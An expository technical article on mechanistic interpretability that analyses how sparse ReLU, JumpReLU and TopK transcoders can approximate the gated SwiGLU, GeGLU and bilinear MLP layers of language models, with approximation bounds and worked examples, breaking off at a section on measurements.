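# Approximating gated and multiplicative MLP layers with sparse ReLU transcoders

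## Gated MLP layers and the transcoders that replace them

A transcoder is a wide neural network layer trained to imitate one layer of a language model, with only a few of its units active at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behavior, build transcoders because the original layers are hard to interpret. Those layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which hold a large share of a language model's parameters. Most current language models use a gated MLP, which multiplies pairs of numbers computed from its input. A transcoder scales a set of fixed directions and adds them up, without multiplying such pairs. How much researchers can conclude about the model from a transcoder depends partly on how closely it can match the gated layer and how large it must be to do so.

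### The MLP in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, represents each token of text (a word or part of a word) as a vector. This vector has 2,560 entries in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer adds two terms to the vector, first one from an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then one from an MLP, which processes each position separately. At any depth, the vector is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier sublayers have added. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

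The MLP receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. With r for the residual stream and x for the normalised copy, the update is

r_new = r + MLP(x), where x = RMSNorm(r).

Gemma 3 also normalises the MLP's output before adding it back. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) corrects for this second normalisation when comparing directions in Gemma 3's weights with directions in a transcoder.

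The older, ungated kind of MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function φ between them:

MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x).

Each row of W_in is a direction in the input space and corresponds to one hidden unit. The dot product of x with that row is z, and φ(z) is the unit's activation. The unit adds the matching column of W_out, scaled by this activation, to the output. Three choices of φ matter here. ReLU is max(0, z). GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, also known as Swish, is z·sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). GELU and SiLU are smooth approximations of ReLU. At z = 2, GELU returns 1.95 and SiLU returns 1.76, and at z = −2 they return −0.05 and −0.24.

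### Gated MLPs

A gated MLP has three matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

For each neuron, the gate projection W_gate computes a number g and the up projection W_up computes a number u. The neuron's activation is a = σ(g)·u, where σ is the activation function. The symbol ⊙ denotes this product taken elementwise across neurons. The down projection W_down maps the activations to the output. The layer is a SwiGLU when σ is SiLU and a GeGLU when σ is GELU. Without σ, each activation is the product g·u of two linear functions of the input, so the layer is bilinear.

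A neuron with g = 2 and u = 3 has an activation of 5.28 in a SwiGLU layer, 5.86 in a GeGLU layer and 6 in a bilinear layer. Reversing the sign of u reverses the sign of the activation in all three. Reversing the sign of g instead gives −0.72, −0.14 and −6. In the SwiGLU and GeGLU layers, σ shrinks the activation toward zero when g is well below zero, while in a bilinear layer g and u are interchangeable. A gated neuron can also take large negative values, which a ReLU unit cannot.

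Shazeer (2020) introduced these layers to transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, borrowing the gate from earlier work on convolutional networks. Shazeer trained versions of T5, a transformer with twelve encoder layers and twelve decoder layers, to fill in missing stretches of text. A gated layer has three matrices and a plain one has two, so the gated versions had 2,048 hidden units per layer instead of 3,072 to keep parameters and computation equal. The table gives the log-perplexity on held-out text after 524,288 training steps (lower is better).

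| Layer | Activation of one hidden unit | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, g) | 1.677 |
| GELU | GELU(g) | 1.679 |
| SiLU | SiLU(g) | 1.683 |
| GLU | sigmoid(g)·u | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | g·u | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | max(0, g)·u | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g)·u | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | GELU(g)·u | 1.633 |

Among the ungated layers, the choice of activation function hardly matters. Multiplying by a second projection matters much more. The bilinear layer does this without a nonlinear function and still improves on ReLU by 0.029, about 70% of the 0.041 that SwiGLU gains. Shazeer ran each full training only once, but repeated shorter runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.010. The gap between ReLU and the bilinear layer is well above this variation, but the gap between SwiGLU and GeGLU is not. Most of the benefit seems to come from the multiplication, which a transcoder lacks.

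Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and credited it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Some later tests have reproduced the improvement. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) found a final loss of 1.865 for a plain transformer with 223 million parameters, compared with 1.807 with GeGLU and 1.806 with SwiGLU. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) confirmed that bilinear layers are competitive, with equal loss for equal training time and marginally worse loss for equal data. They are interested in these layers because each output is a quadratic function of the input, and its coefficients form an interaction matrix that can be computed from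 the weights.

A larger and more recent comparison is less favourable to gating. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models using the same recipe and scored them on twelve benchmarks. GeGLU was indistinguishable from the SwiGLU baseline. An ungated squared-ReLU layer with the same number of parameters averaged 48.8% against the baseline's 48.3%, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. Convention may be part of the reason gated layers are now so common.

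Gated MLPs are nevertheless dominant. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted variant and gives Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral as examples. Llama's design also spreads through shared code. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) counted 47 architectures in the Hugging Face library of model implementations that take at least one core block from Llama. Gemma models use GeGLU with a common tanh-based approximation to GELU. The MLPs are large, with 10,240 neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and 14,336 in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs, use the same gated formula inside every expert.

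### The transcoder

Interpretability researchers would like to explain an MLP one neuron at a time, but a single neuron often activates on many unrelated concepts. One response is the sparse autoencoder, a wide layer that reconstructs a model's internal vectors from a small number of learned directions. It shows which directions are present in a vector. It does not show how the MLP computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up a variant that others had proposed but not explored, in which the wide layer receives the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Their transcoder is

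z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec.

Each hidden unit, or latent, has a row of W_enc as its encoder direction and a column of W_dec as its decoder direction. The encoder direction and a bias determine how strongly the latent activates, and the latent adds its decoder direction, scaled by that activation, to the output. Both directions stay the same for every input. The number of latents, called the dictionary width, is usually much larger than the dimension of x. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of transcoders and autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, and most of its transcoders have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents per layer.

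Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁.

The left-hand term is the squared error. The right-hand term penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most latents to zero on any token. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a larger error.

That penalty is proportional to the size of each active latent, so training shrinks activations that should be large as well as those that should be zero. Two other encoders avoid this by separating which latents are active from how active they are. A TopK encoder keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU encoder gives each latent its own learned threshold θ and returns z unchanged when z exceeds θ, and zero otherwise; with θ = 0.5, an input of 0.4 gives 0 and an input of 0.6 gives 0.6. JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, whereas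 TopK caps it at k. The transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 use JumpReLU and penalise the number of active latents directly. That number does not change smoothly with θ, so McDougall and colleagues have to use an estimated gradient to train the thresholds. Some of their transcoders also have a skip connection, a linear map from input to output. None of these variations adds a product of two input-dependent numbers to the layer.

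### Why circuit analysts want a linear decoder

The attraction of the transcoder's form lies in circuit analysis, which looks for the small set of components responsible for a particular behaviour and for the connections between them. Suppose latent i in an early layer has activation z_i and decoder direction d_i. It adds z_i·d_i to the residual stream. A latent j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction e_j. The direct contribution of i to j, before j's own threshold applies, is therefore

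z_i · (d_i · e_j).

Only the activation z_i depends on the text. The dot product in brackets is fixed by the weights, so an analyst can compute it once for each pair of latents. If the dot product is 0.5, an early latent with activation 3 contributes 1.5, and one with activation 6 contributes 3. In the original MLP, by contrast, the effect of one input direction on one output direction passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons and depends on the rest of the input, so a measurement on one sentence may not hold for the next.

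The formula covers only the direct path between two latents and leaves out any effect that passes through MLPs in between. The normalisation before the later MLP divides by a number that depends on the input, which the analyst has to treat as a constant. Information that travels between tokens passes through attention, where the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by an attention score. The contribution is linear only if the analyst also holds the scores fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, which does not explain where the attention patterns come from.

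Within those limits the method worked well on their models. For one latent in the first layer of GPT2-small, they multiplied the encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski" scored highest, so they could infer from the weights alone that the latent responds to surnames, most of them Polish. They also traced a latent in a later layer back through its strongest connections without looking at the text that activated it. They found a semicolon at the current token, preceded by a year, a surname and an opening bracket, and guessed that the latent marks semicolons inside academic citations. When they then looked at the activating text, it supported the guess. Finally, they rated 50 transcoder latents and 50 autoencoder latents from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38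 of the autoencoder latents interpretable.

All of this evidence comes from GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which have ungated MLPs with GELU. A transcoder has nearly the right form for such a layer. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17, so a transcoder with one latent per neuron, using the neuron's own input and output directions, would copy the layer closely. Training then has to find a version with fewer active units, which is difficult but does not require a new kind of operation. SwiGLU and GeGLU layers cannot be copied this way, so the success of transcoders on GPT-2 and Pythia is weak evidence that they will work on Gemma or Llama.

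### Measuring a replacement

Researchers judge a transcoder by how few latents it activates per token and by how much the model's behavior changes when the transcoder replaces the MLP layer. L0 measures the first, as the average number of latents active on a token. If three tokens activate 40, 50 and 60 latents, L0 is 50.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the variance of the true MLP output. A replacement that always predicts the average output has an FVU of 1, and a worse replacement has an FVU above 1.

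A low FVU does not guarantee that the model still works, because an error of a given size may greatly degrade the model's predictions in one direction and have no effect in another. The remaining two measures therefore test the whole model with the transcoder in place of the MLP. The increase in cross-entropy loss measures how much worse the model predicts the actual next token after this replacement. For comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues also recorded the loss when they replaced the MLP's output with its average over the dataset, which serves as a worst case.

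KL divergence compares the two full sets of predicted probabilities. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the model with the transcoder gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the correct token is the one at 0.5. The loss on this token is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42 because the other two probabilities are swapped. Shabalin and Piotrowski separate reconstruction, which FVU measures, from replacement, which KL divergence measures, and show that one can improve without the other. Neither measure directly tests whether the transcoder would respond to a small change in its input as the MLP does, which depends on their first derivatives.

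### Products against thresholded sums

Along any output direction, a gated MLP and a transcoder both compute a weighted sum over their hidden units, with weights that do not depend on the input. Each term in the gated MLP's sum has the form σ(g)·u, where both factors depend on the input, while each term in the transcoder's sum has the form ReLU(e·x + b), which applies a threshold to a single number.

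In a SwiGLU neuron, the effect of changing one projection depends continuously on the other. For example, raising u by 1 raises the activation by 0.73 if g is 1 and by 1.76 if g is 2. By contrast, an active ReLU or JumpReLU latent always responds to a given change in its input by the same amount. As long as the same latents stay active, the transcoder's whole output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

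The two kinds of unit also grow at different rates. When the input is multiplied by a large factor t, a ReLU or GELU unit grows in proportion to t, while a gated neuron with a positive gate grows in proportion to t². *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) reports the same obstacle in the opposite direction, that no single SwiGLU unit without biases can reproduce a GELU unit exactly. In a real model, normalisation largely prevents the whole input from growing this way, but two features can still strengthen together while others weaken. A neuron whose gate reads one of the two and whose up projection reads the other will then grow with their product. A transcoder can follow that curve only by switching latents on and off as the features strengthen.

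## Multiplying two features with ReLU latents

The simplest thing a gated neuron can do is multiply the strengths of two features, x and y. In a bilinear layer these are just the neuron's g and u. A ReLU transcoder has to build the same product out of thresholded sums. Along one output direction, a transcoder with N latents computes

T(x, y) = c + Σᵢ dᵢ · ReLU(pᵢx + qᵢy + bᵢ).

The encoder supplies p, q and b, and the decoder supplies d. How well T can match xy depends on the values x and y take. If both vary continuously, no finite number of latents gives the exact product, although eight latents come within 0.0625 of it when both features lie between −1 and 1. If one feature is always 0 or 1 and the other stays between 0 and 1, a single latent gives the exact product.

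### Why a finite layer is never exact

Each latent switches between off and on at a straight line in the (x, y) plane. N such lines cut the plane into finitely many regions, and within each region T is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. On a small square with side h inside one region, the sum of a function's values at the top-right and bottom-left corners, minus its values at the other two, is 0 for any affine function and h² for xy. With corners at 0.2 and 0.3, xy gives 0.09 + 0.04 − 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.01. The mixed second derivative ∂²/∂x∂y of xy is 1 everywhere, while that of T is 0 inside every region. Adding latents makes the regions smaller but leaves this derivative of T at 0 inside them.

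A second argument is that products and ReLU layers grow at different rates. Doubling both x and y quadruples their product but only doubles the output of a ReLU layer without biases. With biases, the output's slope can change as the inputs grow, but only at finitely many points, and past the last of these the output grows linearly. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why piecewise-linear networks extrapolate poorly on tasks with multiplicative structure.

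Normalisation keeps the whole input from doubling, but two features can still double together while the others barely shrink. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, show that RMSNorm puts every vector of n entries on a sphere of radius √n before it applies the learned gain. The gain then stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. In Gemma 3 4B, the squares of the 2,560 entries add up to 2,560 before the gain. Suppose x and y are the components of this vector along two perpendicular unit directions. If both rise from 1 to 2, their product quadruples, but the sum of their squares rises only from 2 to 8, so the remaining components have to shrink by only about 0.1%.

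The first argument also holds on the sphere. A quadratic polynomial that is zero on a patch of the sphere must be a multiple of Σxᵢ² − n, the polynomial that defines the sphere, and xy minus an affine function is never such a multiple.

### Building the product from two squares

An old identity turns the problem into one that ReLU latents handle well:

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²].

Each square is a function of one variable, so a piecewise linear function can approximate it. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) computes products this way, and Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, uses a similar identity with three squares.

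Let x and y lie in [−1, 1], so that s = x + y lies in [−2, 2]. Divide the interval from 0 to 2 into m equal parts of length h = 2/m, mark the points of the parabola s² at their ends, and join neighbouring points with straight segments. The first segment has slope h, and the slope rises by 2h at each joint. For positive s, the chain is therefore

h·ReLU(s) + 2h·ReLU(s − h) + … + 2h·ReLU(s − (m − 1)h),

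which takes m latents. Negative s needs the mirror image, with another m. The square of d = x − y needs the same again, so the total is 4m. The latents for s add to the output and those for d subtract from it. With m = 2, the part for s is

¼[ReLU(s) + 2·ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(−s) + 2·ReLU(−s − 1)].

Between two joints a and b, the segment lies above the parabola by (s − a)(b − s), which is largest halfway, at h²/4 = 1/m². After the factor of ¼, each approximate square is too high by between 0 and 1/(4m²). The construction subtracts one square from the other, so these errors partly cancel and the product is off by at most 1/(4m²). The general bound in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* adds the two errors, which would give 1/(2m²).

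At most m + 1 of the 4m latents are active at once. Since s has only one sign at a time, at least half of its latents are off at any time, and the same goes for d. The number of active latents is |s|/h rounded up for s and |d|/h rounded up for d. The sum |x + y| + |x − y| equals twice the larger of |x| and |y|, which is at most 2, so the two counts add up to at most m before rounding and m + 1 after.

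With m = 2 there are 8 latents, at most 3 of them active, and the error is at most 0.0625. With m = 5 there are 20 latents, at most 6 of them active, and the error is at most 0.01. The table gives worked examples at a few points, with the number of active latents in brackets.

| x | y | xy | Output of 8 latents | Output of 20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 (1) | 0.07 (2) |
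| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 (1) | 0.26 (3) |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.25 (3) | 0.26 (5) |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.48 | −0.50 (3) | −0.48 (5) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (2) | 0 (6) |

The first row is a worst case for the smaller version. In the last row, a bilinear neuron's activation would be zero, but the larger version has six active latents whose contributions cancel out. An analyst who looked at any one of them would see a latent that responds to x, with no sign of the multiplication. The approximation also holds only in the range its joints were chosen for. At x = y = 2, the 20 latents give 2.8, while the true product is 4.

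The average error is much smaller than the maximum. If x and y are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], the mean squared error is 1/(90m⁴) and the variance of the product is 1/9, so the FVU is 1/(10m⁴). That is 0.00625 for m = 2 and 0.00016 for m = 5. Even m = 1 leaves only 10% of the variance unexplained. Its four latents compute ½(|x + y| − |x − y|), which is the smaller of |x| and |y| with the sign of the product. The impossibility of an exact match therefore has little effect on FVU for a single product, and the main concern is how many latents each product uses.

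A skip connection reduces the total from 4m latents to 4m − 2. Since ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = 2·ReLU(s) − s, one latent and the skip connection's linear map can replace the two latents at the central joint of each square.

The difficulty comes as much from ReLU being piecewise linear as from the lack of an explicit multiplication. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) proves that four hidden units with any smooth nonlinear activation function can multiply two numbers to any accuracy. The four units receive x + y, −x − y, x − y and −x + y, the same combinations as above. Near a point where the activation function curves, it is close to a parabola, so the network scales its inputs down to that range and scales the result back up. With ReLU, the same circuit gives the m = 1 approximation at every scale, because ReLU has no curvature. A smooth activation function in the encoder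 would avoid this limit but lose sparsity, because smooth units such as GELU are almost never exactly zero.

### How few latents could suffice

Yarotsky shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs at least a constant times 1/√ε units to approximate a smooth, non-affine function with maximum error below ε. The two-square construction uses 4m = 2/√ε latents, so its latent count grows at the slowest possible rate as ε shrinks.

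The proof works by counting segments. Along any straight line through the input space, a ReLU layer's output consists of straight segments, and a layer with few units has few of them. At least one must then be long, and a long segment cannot stay close to a curve. The product equals x² along the diagonal y = x, and the explicit constant in Yarotsky's argument gives a lower bound of 4 latents for an error of 0.01. A slightly more careful count improves this bound. A line crosses each latent's boundary at most once, so N latents give at most N + 1 segments, and the best straight fit to x² over a length ℓ has a maximum error of ℓ²/8. This raises the lower bound to 7, so the true minimum is between 7 and 20.

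*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2016) gives a more relevant bound, because it applies to squared error, which transcoder training minimises. On the interval [0, 1], any approximation of a quadratic p₂x² + p₁x + p₀ with n linear segments has a mean squared error of at least p₂²/(180n⁴). The paper extends the fourth-power rate to smooth functions of several inputs, where n is the number of segments along a line. The FVU of 1/(10m⁴) follows the same rate. Doubling the number of latents for a product therefore divides its squared error by about 16, and no other arrangement of ReLU latents in one layer improves on that rate.

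Yarotsky also shows that a deep ReLU network can approximate x² with a number of units that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Its layers repeatedly apply a tooth-shaped function, and each application doubles the number of teeth. After r applications, the network matches a chain of 2^r segments. A transcoder cannot apply a function repeatedly in this way because none of its latents takes another latent's output as input.

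### One active latent at a time

The two-square construction needs few latents in total but activates several of them. A lookup table is the opposite extreme. It divides the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] into a k × k grid and gives each cell one latent, which is active only in that cell and always contributes the value of the product at the cell's centre. L0 is 1, but the table needs k² latents. The error is largest in the corner cells, where it reaches nearly 2/k, the side length of a cell.

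| Maximum error | Latents with two squares | Most active at once | Latents in the lookup table | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 8 | 3 | about 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 6 | about 40,000 | 1 |

Halving the error multiplies the size of the table by about 4 and the size of the two-square construction by about 1.4. If the inputs take only a few distinct values, as the digits in an addition do, the table stays small.

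The comparison would be closer if each cell could have its own affine function, since a 10 × 10 grid would then achieve an error of 0.01. Latents don't allow this, because a single encoder direction determines both where a latent is active and how its activation changes there. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) similarly proves that sparse autoencoders are less accurate than a model with a separate affine map in every region. It describes the lost accuracy as a tradeoff for latents that keep the same meaning across regions.

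A ReLU layer cannot implement the lookup table. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one ReLU latent can isolate a set of inputs only if a flat boundary separates the whole set from everything else. A cell in the middle of the grid has other cells on every side, so no single latent can isolate it. Adding several latents together does not help, because each latent bends the output along a whole line, which continues past the edge of the cell.

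### What JumpReLU and TopK change

The impossibility result also holds for the other two encoders, JumpReLU and TopK. Budd and colleagues show that these layers are also affine within each of finitely many regions, so the mixed second derivative is still 0 there. Unlike a ReLU layer, their outputs can jump at the boundaries between regions.

For JumpReLU, the jump has a simple form. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write the function as ReLU(z − θ) plus a step of height θ at the threshold. The latent is still active on one side of a flat boundary, as a ReLU latent is, so it cannot isolate a cell either. Nor do the jumps help with a square, since the best straight fits to a parabola on neighbouring intervals of equal length already meet at the joint. Each latent still adds only one boundary along a line, and the segment-counting bounds apply unchanged. The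 result therefore covers both kinds of model that Shabalin and Piotrowski compare in one of their analyses, a ReLU transcoder for Gemma 2 2B and a JumpReLU transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B. (Both are cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can also write to later layers.)

TopK makes more of a difference. Whether a latent is active depends on how its score compares with the others, so Zhang and colleagues point out that its active region can be non-convex, or even split into several pieces. Budd and colleagues work out the exact geometry. With k = 1, the regions are the cells of a power diagram, a partition in which each point belongs to the centre with the smallest squared distance after a fixed adjustment for each centre. This makes the lookup table possible. If each latent has the centre (p, q) of its cell as its encoder direction and −½(p² + q²) as its bias, the latent with the nearest centre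 always has the highest score. Adding the same large constant to every bias keeps the ranking and makes the winning activation almost constant, so the decoder can turn it into the value pq.

This solution depends on k = 1. With a larger k, the latents of neighbouring cells also become active because they rank next. A fixed k is also poorly suited to the two-square construction, because the number of latents it needs varies from zero, when both features are absent, to m + 1.

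Competition can also remove latents that the construction needs. At x = 0.8 and y = −0.6, the eight-latent version has three active latents, with activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4. If stronger latents elsewhere in the dictionary displace the weakest of the three, the output moves from −0.50 to −0.55, and the error grows from 0.02 to 0.07. However, TopK is not limited to N + 1 segments. The active set can change wherever two latents swap places in the ranking, and N latents form more than N pairs once N exceeds 3. The ReLU bounds therefore do not directly apply to TopK.

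### Products that need only one latent

Computing the product takes far fewer latents when one of the factors takes few values. If y is constant, say 0.7, the product is 0.7x, which is linear in x. One latent can compute it if x is never negative, and a skip connection can compute it without any latents.

Two features that are each either 0 or 1 are almost as easy. Their product is the logical AND, and Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use the fact that

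ReLU(x + y − 1)

computes it exactly. The latent receives 1 when both features are present and 0 or −1 otherwise. The sum of the two features is enough to determine their product here, which is not true of continuous values: 0.5 and 0.5 have the same sum as 1 and 0. The same trick works for more than two features. For three, the latent is ReLU(x + y + z − 2).

A layer with one latent for each pair of on-off features would be very wide, since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. Hänni and colleagues show how to compute the AND of every pair with far fewer hidden units if only a few features are present at a time. Each unit receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. The network reads off the AND of a pair by averaging the units whose subsets contain both features. Other features occasionally activate some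 of these units, but averaging keeps the error small. When each feature has its own input coordinate, the number of units needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. When the features overlap in the input, as researchers believe they do in language models, the number of units grows faster but still more slowly than the number of features.

These savings are hard for a transcoder to use. Every co-occurring pair activates a group of units whose size grows with the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of features, so the layer is narrower but its L0 is higher. Each unit also responds to many unrelated pairs, and researchers train transcoders to avoid such units. It is also unclear how often trained models share units this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, reports a small network that learned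 to compute the absolute values of many features with shared units, where separate circuits would use two ReLUs per feature. But it warns that what such networks learn depends on their architecture and training loss.

The remaining easy case most closely resembles a gated neuron. Let x be a gate that is either 0 or 1, and let y be any value between 0 and 1. The latent ReLU(x + y − 1) again gives the exact product xy. It returns y when x = 1, and it returns 0 when x = 0 because its input is then never positive. If y instead ranges from 0 to B, ReLU(y + Bx − B) gives the exact product.

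The gate does not have to be perfectly binary. If x always lies within 0.1 of 0 or 1, the error of ReLU(x + y − 1) is at most 0.09. If x can take any value between 0 and 1, the error reaches 0.25, at x = y = 0.5. How hard a gated neuron is to imitate therefore depends on how often its gate is partly open on real text. It also depends on the sign of y, since a value that can be negative needs a second latent even when the gate is perfectly binary.

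## The sign of a gated neuron and the two latents it needs

A gated neuron multiplies u by σ(g), and only u can be strongly negative. σ(g) is positive whenever g is, and never falls below −0.28 for SiLU or −0.17 for GELU. The gate therefore mostly determines whether the neuron acts. The sign of u determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output direction, a column of W_down, whereas a ReLU latent can only add its decoder direction.

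*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in OLMo-7B, an open model with SwiGLU layers, that can make the word "when" more or less likely. Its gate is open when the model is not already predicting "when", and u depends on whether words about time are likely. The neuron makes "when" more likely if they are and less likely if they are not. Either effect can count as the positive activation, because reversing the signs of both the neuron's row of W_up and its column of W_down leaves the output unchanged.

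| g | u | SwiGLU | GeGLU | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 5.99 | 6 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −5.99 | −6 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.01 | −6 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 6 |

The three kinds of neuron have nearly the same activation when g is positive. When g and u are both negative, the bilinear neuron is as active as when both are positive, but the other two are almost off. A bilinear neuron has the same activation for an input and its negation, since (−g)(−u) = gu. In a SwiGLU neuron, the two activations differ but add up to gu (here 5.72 + 0.28 = 6), because SiLU(g) − SiLU(−g) = g. The same holds for GELU. A transcoder therefore has to approximate four regions of strong activity for a bilinear neuron, but only two for a gated one, one for each sign of u.

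### Exact gating of a signed value

Let y be a gate that is either 0 or 1, and let x be a value between −1 and 1. Two latents with opposite decoder directions give the exact product:

ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(−x + y − 1).

When y = 1, this is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. For x = −0.6, only the right-hand latent is active, and the output is −0.6. When y = 0, the inputs to the two latents are x − 1 and −x − 1, which are never positive, so the output is 0.

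A single latent cannot do this. While the gate is closed, the output has to stay at 0 as x varies, so the latent must be off and the output bias must be 0. When the gate opens, the latent can produce values of only one sign. A skip connection makes a one-latent solution possible, x + 1 − y − ReLU(x + 1 − 2y), but that latent is active when the gate is closed. If the gate is usually closed, as it would be for a rare feature, this solution reduces width but greatly increases L0.

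*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) proves the two-unit formula for any range. If x lies between −C and C, the bias and the weight on the gate both grow to C:

ReLU(x + Cy − C) − ReLU(−x + Cy − C).

A layer with 2n units can therefore gate n signed values exactly. The paper uses this construction in a transformer with hand-set weights, so it doesn't show whether training would produce the same solution.

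The pair of latents is less accurate when the gate is only partly open. *Neural network realization of binary refinement iterates via a two-chart atlas selector* (2026) shows that, for a gate y between 0 and 1, the pair shrinks the magnitude of x by C(1 − y), or returns 0 if the magnitude is smaller than that. With C = 1 and a gate of 0.9, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.7, close to the true product of 0.72. With C = 10, the pair subtracts 1 and returns 0 for the same value. A pair that must cover a wide range of values therefore needs a gate very close to 0 or 1.

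The gate of a SwiGLU neuron, σ(g), keeps growing with g, so it is not this kind of switch, and two latents can only approximate the neuron.

### One input direction for each sign

Shabalin and Piotrowski treat every gated neuron as two units, called sign-split neurons. One has the activation max(0, a) and writes the neuron's column of W_down. The other has the activation max(0, −a) and writes the same column with its sign reversed. The split does not change the layer's output, and at most one of the two units is active at a time. It doubles the width, to 20,480 units per layer in Gemma 3 4B. They then keep only the strongest units on each token, usually 32, 64 or 128, to compare the MLP with a transcoder on equal terms.

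Each unit now writes one direction, as a latent does, but it still reads two. To find a single direction that could replace them, Shabalin and Piotrowski take the gradient of the activation, which is the direction in input space that increases it fastest. With W_gate and W_up standing for the neuron's own rows, the gradient is

∇a = σ′(g)·u·W_gate + σ(g)·W_up.

When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g and its slope σ′(g) is close to 1, so

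∇a ≈ u·W_gate + g·W_up.

If g and |u| are about equal, the two rows have about the same weight in the gradient. The gradient then points along the neuron's effective encoder, which is W_up + W_gate when u is positive and W_up − W_gate when u is negative.

A ReLU latent for the negative side has to read W_gate − W_up, the reverse of the second direction, W_up − W_gate. At g = 3 and u = −2, the second direction gives −5, which ReLU sets to 0, while the reversed direction gives 5. With that correction, the effective encoders match the exact solution for a 0/1 gate, whose latents read gate plus value and gate minus value.

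The effective encoders also match the two-square construction of a product, which subtracts ¼(g − u)² from ¼(g + u)². When g and u are close, (g − u)² is small and the activation is close to ¼(g + u)². This approximation gives 6.25 instead of 6 at g = 3 and u = 2, but 9 instead of 5 at g = 5 and u = 1. If the two rows have equal length, the same two directions are the eigenvectors of the neuron's interaction matrix.

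The gate and up rows must also have equal length for the two effective encoders to be orthogonal, because the dot product of W_up + W_gate and W_up − W_gate is ‖W_up‖² − ‖W_gate‖². Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the encoders as approximately orthogonal because the gate and up rows are, but orthogonal rows with lengths 2 and 1 would give encoders with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Scaling both rows to unit length before adding and subtracting them would avoid this problem.

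### Measurements on trained models

There is a statistical reason to expect g and |u| to be similar in size when the activation is strong. If g and u are independent normal variables with a variance of 1, a product of 9 is more likely to come from two moderately large numbers, such as 3 × 3, than from one very large number, such as 9 × 1. When the product is 9, the larger number is within a factor of about 1.4 of the smaller two-thirds of the time, compared with a factor of about 2.4 when the product is 1.

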